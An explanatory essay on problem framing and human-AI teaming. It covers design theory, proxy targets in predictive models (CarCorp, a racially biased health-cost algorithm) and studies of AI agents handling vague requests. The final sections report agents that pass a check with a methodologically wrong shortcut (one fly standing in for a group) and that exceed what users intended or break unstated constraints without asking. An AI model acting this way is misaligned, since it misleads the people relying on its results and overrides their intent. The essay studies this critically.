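# Human-AI teaming and the risks of letting AI systems frame the problem

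## What are problem framing and human-AI teaming?

Problem framing means deciding what the problem in a situation is, including what to attend to, whose interests count and what a solution would have to achieve. In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The idea of problem framing comes from design and planning, while human-AI teaming comes largely from research on automation and on military teams. The two are now connected because AI systems take part in framing. Sometimes a person asks an AI system to work out what is wrong. Often the person asks for something else and states only part of the problem, and the system fills in the rest in its answer.

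The standard example of framing is a slow elevator. In *Are You Solving the Right Problems?*, Wedell-Wedellsborg (2017) asks readers to imagine owning an office building where tenants complain about the wait and threaten to break their leases. Most people suggest a new elevator, a stronger motor or a better control algorithm, but building managers suggest putting mirrors beside the doors. People lose track of time when they have their reflections to look at, so they complain less even though the elevator is no faster.

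Each proposal rests on a frame, which is one view of what the problem is. Someone who thinks the problem is speed will consider motors and algorithms but not mirrors, while someone who thinks it is a boring wait will readily think of mirrors and see a new motor as needlessly expensive. Wedell-Wedellsborg adds another frame, peak demand, in which too many people want the elevator at once and the landlord might get firms to stagger their lunch breaks. None of these is the one true problem, and a new elevator would probably work too. It is still useful to look for other frames because one of them may be a better problem to solve.

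Reframing means replacing the given frame with another. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, warn that people often mistake it for rephrasing. "The elevator takes too long to arrive at nine in the morning" is more exact than "the elevator is slow", but it still frames the problem as speed. Asking for causes can just as easily leave the frame unchanged. The "5 Whys" technique, which involves asking why repeatedly, may lead from the slow elevator to the old motor to the maintenance budget without considering the people waiting in the lobby.

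A problem definition is a frame written down precisely enough to work on, such as "bring the average wait below thirty seconds" or "halve the number of complaints by spring." The mirrors would fail the first definition, because they don't shorten the wait, but may meet the second. The choice of frame therefore also determines what will later count as evidence that the solution worked.

The elevator story is a teaching device, told without a named building or complaint figures. Wedell-Wedellsborg also reports a case with figures, from dog shelters in Los Angeles. Rescue groups had long treated the problem as too few adopters. Owners handing in their dogs accounted for about 30% of the intake, and many volunteers condemned them as heartless. Lori Weise, who runs one such group, saw the problem as poverty. A landlord might demand a deposit, or a family might have no way to get a ten-dollar rabies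 shot. From 2013 her staff asked people at the shelter door whether they would rather keep the animal, and helped if they said yes. Three quarters wanted to keep it, and the average cost per pet fell from $85 to about $60. This is the organisation's own before-and-after comparison, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it clearly shows the frame changing from blaming owners to helping them. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021) list blaming individuals instead of the system among the common patterns in how people frame social problems.

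### Problems that arrive without a structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, came at the matter from the machine's side. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- There is a "problem space", a representation that can describe the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
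- The same representation covers the possible moves from one state to another.
- Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into such a representation.
- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of those actions accurately.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these. Simon's example is an architect designing a house from scratch. The architect starts with no definite test of a good house and no way to list every structure and material that might come up (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides). Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs leaked, for example, which he presumably did not intend.

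The General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Simon helped to create, could start on a problem only after a person had framed it by supplying a description of the goal, terms for describing each state, and the operations that lead from one state to the next. Simon thought this was normal. In his view, problems in the world start out as ill-structured problems (ISPs), and the well-structured ones are "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers". He noted that AI researchers tended to leave the formalising to informal discussion rather than include it in their theories or programs.

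Simon acknowledged that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it once it is structured. But he and his collaborator Allen Newell rejected the idea that solving a structured problem is just clerical work. They argued that if it were, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because its structure would serve for all the others. Simon also saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason why AI systems would need an unknown new process to deal with ill-structured ones.

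In the same year the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave a less hopeful account of problems in social policy, which they called "wicked", meaning resistant to solution. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and the planner can never say the work is finished. Its solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and every attempt has consequences that the planner cannot undo. Above all, people can explain the same problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines how they try to solve it.

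Rittel and Webber gave chess as an example of a "tame" problem, in contrast to wicked ones, whereas Simon classed playing a whole game of chess as an ill-structured problem. They differed mostly over what makes a problem hard. Simon emphasised limited capacity. The best chess move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score, and the top-scoring move may still lose the game. Rittel and Webber were thinking of disputes over goals. Two residents of a city may not agree on what a good housing policy would achieve, whereas chess players agree on what winning is. More computing power helps with limited capacity, but it is much less clear that it helps with disputes over goals.

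### Who constructs the problem

In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, used the term "problem setting" for the process in which practitioners name what they will attend to and frame the context in which they will attend to it. Choosing what to do is a technical matter when the goals are fixed and clear, but when the goals conflict, there is no problem to solve yet and the practitioner has to construct one.

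Schön's largest example is urban crime in the United States. People had blamed it on the layout of cities, on police and courts that failed to punish swiftly, on a culture of poverty and on human evil. In the late 1960s the Kerner Commission, a presidential inquiry into urban riots, gave official standing to the view that crime was the expression of a racist society. Schön says Lyndon Johnson's social programmes were partly a response to that view. Later a "law and order" frame took over, and policies of quick arrest and punishment followed. Schön concluded that the struggle to define a situation "is always both intellectual and political".

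He was also wary of experts who claim purely technical knowledge. He argued that they impose ready-made categories on a situation and ignore or explain away whatever does not fit, including the people in it. They feel responsible for delivering techniques, but do not feel free or obliged to help set the objectives. *On the Politics of Design Framing Practices* (2022) takes the political point further by arguing for "counter-framing", a practice meant to unsettle the norms that an established frame carries.

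Kees Dorst, a design researcher in Sydney, gave the idea a more formal shape. In Dorst, *The Nature of Design Thinking* (2010), reasoning of every kind is a matter of filling in one scheme: a *what* (the thing) plus a *how* (the working principle) leads to a result, or, in design, to a *value* that someone wants. The kinds of reasoning differ in which parts are missing. Applied to the elevator, they look like this:

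| Reasoning | Known | Missing | In the elevator case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | what, how | result | Given this motor and this load, how long will people wait? |
| Induction | what, result | how | Given this elevator and these waits, what accounts for them? |
| Abduction-1 | how, value | what | If faster travel will satisfy the tenants, which machine should we buy? |
| Abduction-2 | value | what, how | The tenants should be satisfied. By what means, and with what? |

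Dorst associates Abduction-1 with ordinary problem solving. Abduction-2 is harder because both the *what* and the *how* are unknown, and a designer gets out of it by adopting a frame. The frame is a bet that if we see the wait as boredom and give people something to do, the tenants will be satisfied. This provisionally settles the *how*, so the designer has only the *what* left to find and is back in Abduction-1. Dorst also notes that when a familiar way of working stops producing the value it used to, organisations may first look for a new *what* under the old frame, such as a bigger motor.

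Dorst's later paper, *The core of 'design thinking' and its application* (2011), treats framing and the creation of new frames as core design practices that other organisations could adopt. He later set out nine steps for creating frames, which Shin and colleagues summarise and use in their experiment on reframing with language models. The designer starts with the solutions that have already failed and what makes the problem hard, then studies the people involved, and then considers others who might become involved. The designer identifies underlying themes and candidate frames only after this work, and the last steps check whether a frame leads to anything feasible and useful.

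### What makes a team

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research written mainly with military operations in mind, uses a standard definition of a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities and come together to address a particular goal. An AI system can be a member if it takes on a role and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the others. The survey treats teaming as a step beyond interaction, in which one person operates one machine. Two members can technically make a team, though research on teams usually deals with three or more.

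The committee clarifies that calling an AI system a "teammate" does not imply that it is human or resembles a human. A handler and a dog make a good team, and the committee thinks that pairing may be a better model than two colleagues. The word also does not imply that people give up control, since belonging to a team is separate from commanding it. The committee would give AI systems the work that needs speed or a large memory, along with work that people would rather avoid, and leave key decisions and adaptive planning to people.

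Interdependence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. The National Academies describe an experiment in which three crew members, one of them a software agent, controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on each target. The human members then adopted the agent's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

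The definition also describes the team as coming together around a goal, but doesn't specify where the goal came from. The committee says teammates need aligned goals, but admits that the meaning of "goal alignment" is unclear and lists it as a subject that needs research.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long described the division of labour between people and machines by levels of automation. The National Academies define a level as the amount of control or authority that an AI system has over a task. Suppose the landlord installs software to manage the slow elevator, and gives the software and the building manager the task of shortening the wait.

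At a low level, the software measures the queues and displays them, and the manager decides where idle cars should stand. At a middle level, it recommends a plan, such as holding two cars at the lobby until half past nine, and the manager approves or rejects it. At a high level, it moves the cars by itself while the manager watches and can step in.

The level of automation matters for safety. In what researchers call the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves performance while it works, but makes people more dependent on it, so performance may be worse when it fails. A manager who has not had to think about queues for a year will be slow to notice a broken sensor, and even slower to work out what to do. Critics object that the scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of labour in advance. Defenders reply that levels can shift from moment to moment, and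 that designers have to decide who does what anyway.

Both sides are arguing about how to divide an existing task. In the elevator building, the task at every level is to shorten the wait, so mirrors are not an option whether the manager makes every decision by hand or only watches. Scales of this kind measure each party's share of the work but reveal little about who set the task. An AI system could rank at the bottom, with people approving its every action, and still have framed the problem if those people took their task from a summary it wrote.

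A related measure, granularity of control, comes somewhat closer. It describes how specific a person's instructions have to be. Goal-based control is at one end, where the person supplies only a high-level goal. This is nearly delegated discretion, in which the person hands over the judgement of how to pursue a goal. Even then, the scheme assumes that the person knows the goal.

### Terms for leaning on a machine too much

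Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when using one's own judgement or checking further would have been better. Trusting an AI system is not always overreliance, since a manager who follows a sound recommendation without checking it may be acting sensibly.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. A manager shows this bias by believing the "no delay" message on a screen while forty people are standing in the lobby.

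Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their later judgement, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. If the first proposal the landlord sees is a $200,000 motor, the landlord may judge later ideas as cheaper or more expensive ways to speed up the elevator, and mirrors may never come up.

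## How does the framing of a problem decide what gets built and whom it serves?

A visitor to the landlord's building can see whether the elevator got a new motor or the lobby got mirrors. The frame behind a predictive model is harder to see because it is often just one column in a table of data. That column holds the target variable, the quantity the model predicts. There is rarely a column for what people really want to know. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may start by looking for personable applicants, find that nobody has measured how personable anyone is, and settle for predicted sales. Sales are then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. The finished software will rank applicants by expected sales, even if the employer meant something else by "good".

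The hiring example comes from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), which studies how one company went through this process. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media business, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews with its data scientists, managers, analysts and executives. Their main case is a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

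### How "better leads" became a credit score

CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have a poor credit score or little credit history. It sells these "leads" to car dealers. The project began when a manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

The staff first had to agree on what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all accept that a good lead brought the dealer business, so the question became whether a given dealer could finance a given person. Dealers had different approval processes, so a person one dealer turned down might be approved by another. The plan was therefore to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

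A matching system has to learn from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said matching was impossible without those records. They advised CarCorp to start collecting them, and meanwhile both teams looked for something in the existing data to use in place of a dealer's decision.

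Credit scores were the natural candidate. Ron, a business analyst, explained that a dealer might finance one person and refuse another with the same age, income and housing costs because their scores differed. But CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads. US law prevented it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give to a company that makes no lending decisions. The scores it did have were approximate ranges from business partners and lending agencies. The new task was to predict the range for the remaining leads.

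The partners' score ranges overlapped. One might use 476–525 while another used 451–500 and 501–550, so Alex, the project's data scientist, had to reconcile them before he could use them as categories. The business analysts then suggested a shortcut. According to market research and trade lore, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan. If that was the cutoff that mattered, Alex needed only two categories, and the question became whether a person's score was above 500.

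Even that didn't make the project work. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which has 500 in the middle, and the best models were only slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold better data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would help unless they bought it, and the team decided not to. The project stopped two months later.

Passi and Barocas describe a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. There was a sensible reason for each proxy, and the stated goal of better leads never changed. By the end, though, the last proxy, the credit score, had become the problem. When Ron explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another and no longer mentioned the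 difficulty of defining a good lead.

### Who would have gained

The matching system and the 500 rule would have served different people. Suppose a man with a score of 480 fills in the form. The matching system would send his details to the dealer most likely to finance him, as long as his chances met some minimum. The 500 rule would discard his form, even if several dealers had lent to people with his score before.

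Matching looks better for a borrower who wants as many chances as possible. But a matching system learns from dealers' habits. If a dealer has been unfairly turning away certain kinds of people, the system will stop sending them to that dealer. The 500 rule ignores those habits and might bring dealers customers they would otherwise never have considered. Passi and Barocas don't say which concern is more serious. The answer depends partly on how biased the dealers had been, which CarCorp could hardly have found out because so few dealers reported their decisions.

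Nobody on the project explicitly debated any of this. Passi and Barocas conclude that a problem formulation is negotiated between goals, available data and the people involved, and that ethical questions seldom come into it explicitly. At CarCorp, the cost of a dataset and the format of a credit score had far more influence than ethical questions did. The researchers studied only this project in detail, choosing it because the work of formulation was especially visible, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. They inferred the effects on borrowers, since neither of the two systems went into use.

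Interviews suggest that the pattern is common. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen their target variables. One was modelling the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it was hard to predict. The data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the lab measurements already in the data. The aim was to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic. Still, the meaning of "complications" had changed because kidney function was easier to predict.

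The participants weighed several criteria, including simplicity, cost and whether the target would work in other places. They were often flexible about validity, which is whether the target captures what they meant to measure. But several had strict cut-offs for accuracy, and one required at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy is a single number, while validity has to be judged from many kinds of evidence.

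There was one clear exception. A data scientist had an accurate model for finding patients at risk of coeliac disease, but realised that it had been trained only on data from people who already looked ill enough for a doctor to test them. The clinic wanted to use it on everyone. When no workaround seemed feasible, the data scientist dropped the project.

### How a target variable can make a model unfair

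Passi and Barocas give three reasons why the choice of target matters for fairness, which they take from earlier work by Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst:

- The target may be more common in some groups than in others. An employer may have a good business reason for choosing it anyway. But the employer may also be using it as a disguise for race or gender, or may have overlooked another target that would serve the business just as well and exclude fewer people.
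- The records may be less accurate for some groups. Police data show arrests, which are a racially biased measure of who commits crimes. A model that learns from arrests will repeat the bias, and testing won't reveal it, because the test data contain the same errors.
- The target may be harder to predict for some groups with the data available. The model will then make more mistakes about them, even if every record is correct.

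The goal itself can be the problem, even when the model is very accurate. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging" at US colleges, where the college uses a model to predict how large a discount would attract each applicant. A college could give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, or it could split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four would pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which would bring in $240,000 over four years.

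Passi and Barocas argue that simply calling such a project wrong from the start overlooks the stage at which people decide what "a good student" means in the data and how to trade quality against cost and diversity. At CarCorp, the goal was harmless enough, and the choices that mattered to borrowers came later.

### Health costs in place of illness

The best-known measurement of a target variable's effects comes from American hospitals. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than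 White patients with the same score.

The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. Although the algorithm did not use race, Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

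The disparity came from the algorithm's target. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes, such as transport, jobs and childcare that make it hard to see a doctor, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

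To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
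| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If the programme had 1,000 places, the first model would offer 141 of them to Black patients and the last would offer 267. The change costs something, since the last model is worse at finding expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on what the programme is for. Saving money was one of its aims, so the maker's choice of cost was reasonable, and it was also standard in the industry. (The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a separate simulation, which replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.)

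The researchers took their results to the company that made the algorithm, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to the paper, putting an improved version into use was a goal for a later round of development. The paper concludes that such biases "are fixable" without any new statistical technique.

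The paper does not name the company, but regulators soon did. In October 2019, New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, a product of its Optum business. They called such results unlawful whether or not anyone intended them, and asked the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

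Later research suggests that it is a little too simple to call these biases fixable. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) points out that people can only switch to a better target if someone has collected the data for it. It gives the example of diabetes, for which a doctor's diagnosis seems a much better measure of illness than a bill, but patients who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. The same concern applies to the count of chronic conditions, which relies on diagnoses in medical records. The count is also a proxy, probably a better one than cost, but it may still miss some of the people whom cost missed.

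*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examined what a hospital can do if it has only the bad proxy. Using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, it trained simple and complex models to predict cost, then tested them on whether a patient would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some of the information could make the predictions both more accurate and more equitable. More information normally helps a model, but here the extra information helps it predict cost, including the part of cost that has nothing to do with illness.

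### The framing trap

Choosing a better target for a model still leaves out the people who use the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that designers fall into a "framing trap" when they promise something about a whole system, such as fairness, after modelling only part of it. They distinguish three frames, each wider than the last. In the algorithmic frame, designers take the data and the target as given and ask only how accurate the model is. In the data frame, they also ask whether the data and the target are biased. In the sociotechnical frame, they also consider the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

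Their example is software that helps US judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, typically by predicting whether the person will fail to appear in court. But when people ask whether the court is fair, they mean its decisions to release, set bail or detain. Suppose the software recommends release for 60 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for the first group but overrules ten of the releases in the second, 60 people are released from one group and 50 from the other. The software's guarantee of equal treatment holds only if the judge always follows its recommendations.

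Doctors in the hospital study had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected only slightly for scores that understated how sick some patients were. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

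Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element within the system's boundary, for instance the judge as well as the software. They accept that nobody can model everything and that a wider boundary makes software harder to build and reuse. They also warn that designers who start from a technology and work outwards never get a chance to ask whether anyone should build it.

### The cockpit door

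The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer (2026), in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, uses an aviation disaster to show that good engineering can make a bad frame more dangerous. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 entered cockpits through flimsy, unlocked doors. Regulators and airlines responded with doors that could withstand bullets and explosions, locked only from the inside, and stayed locked during flight. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked the door and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

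The cockpit door worked as designed. According to Fischer, its designers had defined the problem as keeping intruders out, which assumed that the danger would come from outside the cockpit. If they had defined it as keeping the cockpit under safe control whoever was in the crew, they would have had to consider that a pilot could be the danger. Fischer says the crash led to a rule that two people must always be in the cockpit, so a flight attendant goes in when a pilot comes out.

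Fischer also doubts how much the case can prove. In a list of discussion questions, which includes whether AI could have helped to prevent the disaster, he asks whether it is too easy to construct a compelling story about what might have been, with hindsight and no foresight. His worry is fair, because the assumption that we now know failed was one among many in 2002, and a committee that tried to guard against all of them might never have approved a door. The story also leaves out any hijackings that the doors prevented. The hospital study is stronger evidence because researchers could change the target, run the model again on the same patients and count the difference, whereas nobody can rerun the years after 2001 with a different door.

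### Leaving the formulation to software

Developers now want AI systems to take over some of this work. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of 45 data analysis systems, reports that developers expect such systems to turn vague business goals into tasks, but calls this ability underdeveloped. Related research uses language models to translate written problem descriptions into mathematical ones. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) notes that this approach assumes the description already matches what the person wants. If the description is vague or the person is still undecided, the method cannot detect this.

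Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 language models would choose the right target when writing code for a predictive model. In one setting, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Past records include children who did well because someone investigated and the family got help. A model that learns from all the records may rate similar children as low-risk, and staff who trust it will stop sending help to families who benefit from it. The right target is what would happen to the child if nobody stepped in. With no hint in the request, none of the six older language models used this target in their code, and the five newer ones used it in 23% of their answers. The newer ones nearly always got it right once the request explained how staff decisions affect what happens to children, but they needed that explanation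 from someone who understood the hotline.

In 57% of the newer models' answers about the hotline, the written explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the records, but the code failed to deal with this properly. A careful reader could notice the mismatch and object. But Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

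If CarCorp had given its data to such a system and asked for better leads, the system might well have produced a credit-score model in an afternoon. Nobody would have argued for using salary or the cars in stock, and no data scientist would have told the business team that matching was impossible without the dealers' decisions. Automation would have removed the meetings where someone could have raised the ethical question of what would happen to a borrower with a score of 480, though no one at CarCorp did. Passi and Barocas would also have had no one to interview about why the cutoff was 500.

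## How does an AI system come to frame a problem?

If CarCorp had given its request for better leads to an AI system, the system would have framed the problem by filling in what the request left open. An AI system can also frame a problem when someone asks it to define one, when it sorts interviews or consultation replies into themes that people then treat as the issues, or when it proposes which question a researcher should pursue. People can tell that the system has made a choice much more easily in some of these four cases than in others.

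### Asking for a problem definition

The landlord with the slow elevator could describe the complaints to a chatbot and ask what the real problem is. Some participants in the reframing experiment by Shin and colleagues similarly had a language model generate new frames for a design problem. A person who asks for a frame knows that the reply contains one and can reject it. But the reply still depends on how that person describes the problem. If the landlord writes that tenants are furious about the speed, the answer may well start from speed, since the model cannot observe the tenants waiting in the lobby.

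Few figures exist on how often people ask for this. The closest come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In 14% of the sessions, the main activity was planning a change or working out how an existing system worked. Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

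Deciding what counts as done is part of defining a problem, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made probably include some framing. The figures don't show how much, because planning decisions also include choosing an approach. The analysis also covers only one product, relies on a model's reading of the transcripts and leaves out non-interactive use.

Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but spells out for Claude the rules a script must apply to reconcile the books. The accountant has defined the problem and left Claude to write the code. A colleague who asked for "a script to check the accounts" would also be leaving Claude to decide some of the rules, perhaps without meaning to.

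### Filling the gaps in a request

An AI agent takes a goal, works out a plan and carries it out with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Samir Passi, who co-wrote the CarCorp study, later co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which calls the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". A language model turns the goal into a plan, and the software around it turns the plan into actions. The model may misread the goal, or a tool may fail even when the plan is sound.

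An AI agent can come to frame a problem when people delegate discretion as well as actions. Someone who delegates an action tells the agent which calculation to run, while someone who delegates discretion also lets it decide which calculation would answer the question. In principle the person still defines the problem, but a change of method can change the question, as happened in a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork.

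The laboratory tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's results fell within the permitted range, so it passed. The team found only when they reviewed the run that the agent had used a single fly, one with a lot of labelled data, to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

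The scientists had asked how a group of flies responds to light, but the agent gave them an answer about one fly. Passi and Singh quote the verdict that its result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". For example, if three flies move at 2, 10 and 18 millimetres a second, the middle fly's speed equals the group's average but doesn't show how differently the other two behaved.

The obvious remedy is to spell out the method, and the laboratory argued about how much detail to include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. Ordinary users lose much of the benefit of delegating if they have to write down every detail that matters, and they may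 not know which details matter until they see the result.

### How often agents ask and how often they guess

An agent that meets a gap in a request can ask the person about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue without mentioning the gap. Four papers measured how often agents or chat models ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used ambiguous factual questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents instructions for maintaining software systems, with varying amounts of detail missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write long, referenced reports. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on 48 computer tasks in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the information it receives.

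| Study | Systems | What the requests lacked | Share of runs or replies with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ten older chat models, such as GPT-4.1 | A single clear meaning | About 5% at most |
| Ji and colleagues | Five pairings of a model and a coding agent | To varying degrees, a clear purpose or target | 1.7% to 44.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 12.6% to 18.1% |
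| Wen and colleagues | Two smaller research agents | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Five models in four harnesses | A clear goal, context or set of constraints | 8.5% to 10.7% in three harnesses, 26.6% in the fourth |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Ji and colleagues, for instance, counted questions across all their runs, including some where the instruction was clear enough that the agent didn't need to ask. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 models. Still, in every row, the agents went ahead without asking a question in more than half of the runs.

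An AI system can sometimes answer a question well even when a detail is missing. Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema, and the answer still earned full marks against the original question. But when they removed the mention of surgery from a question about using a drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery, the answer was largely about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When they removed all the important details from a question, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions.

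If agents answer a vaguer question more broadly, the people asking still don't get what they need, although one could argue that it is unfair to fault the agents for this. People do leave such details out. Wen and colleagues studied three junior researchers who had to rewrite their queries to get a satisfactory answer, and 176 of the 203 final versions contained information that was missing from the first. The most common omission was scope, such as the period or population of interest.

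Checking the references in the reports would not have revealed the missing details either, because the proportion of citations that supported the claims did not change significantly when details were missing. A careful reader could check every source in the report on bleeding and find no problem with them, even though the report was about the wrong patients.

The effect of an incomplete request depends heavily on what it omits. Huang and colleagues compared missing goals with missing constraints, which are rules such as which files an agent may open. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks. Without a stated goal, they completed 13.8%, so the person would usually notice that something was wrong. Without the constraints, they completed 77.5%, but they obeyed the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both completed the task and obeyed the rules. The test is harsh because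 it holds agents to rules that nobody gave them, but it is realistic because constraints often protect someone other than the person making the request, and people forget to mention them.

Asking questions would have helped the agents much more with missing goals than with missing constraints. Nobody answered their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assigning each run that contained a question the average result of the same system with full instructions. They estimated that success would rise by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when constraints, which agents seldom asked about, were missing.

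In a related finding, Ji and colleagues report that agents asked for clarification more often as it became less clear which object they should act on, such as which of several old branches of code to delete. Vagueness about the purpose had a less regular effect. Claude Code running the Haiku 4.5 model asked in 30.2% of runs when the purpose was clear and 63.1% when it was fairly vague, but only 49.6% when it was vaguest. They argue that an unclear purpose, unlike an unclear target, doesn't suggest a specific question such as "which branch?" If they are right, agents are least reliable at asking for clarification when a request most needs framing.

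Higher stakes barely changed how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared system. In the paper's abstract, the share of runs that went beyond what the user intended, by changing the wrong thing or too much, is 55.8% to 67.8%, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

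A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still be able to recognise that a question is ambiguous. When Su and Cardie told models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognised ambiguous questions 60% to 80% of the time. Those figures somewhat overstate their ability, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. The same models almost never asked for clarification when they simply had to answer. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful and gives models little reason to express doubt.

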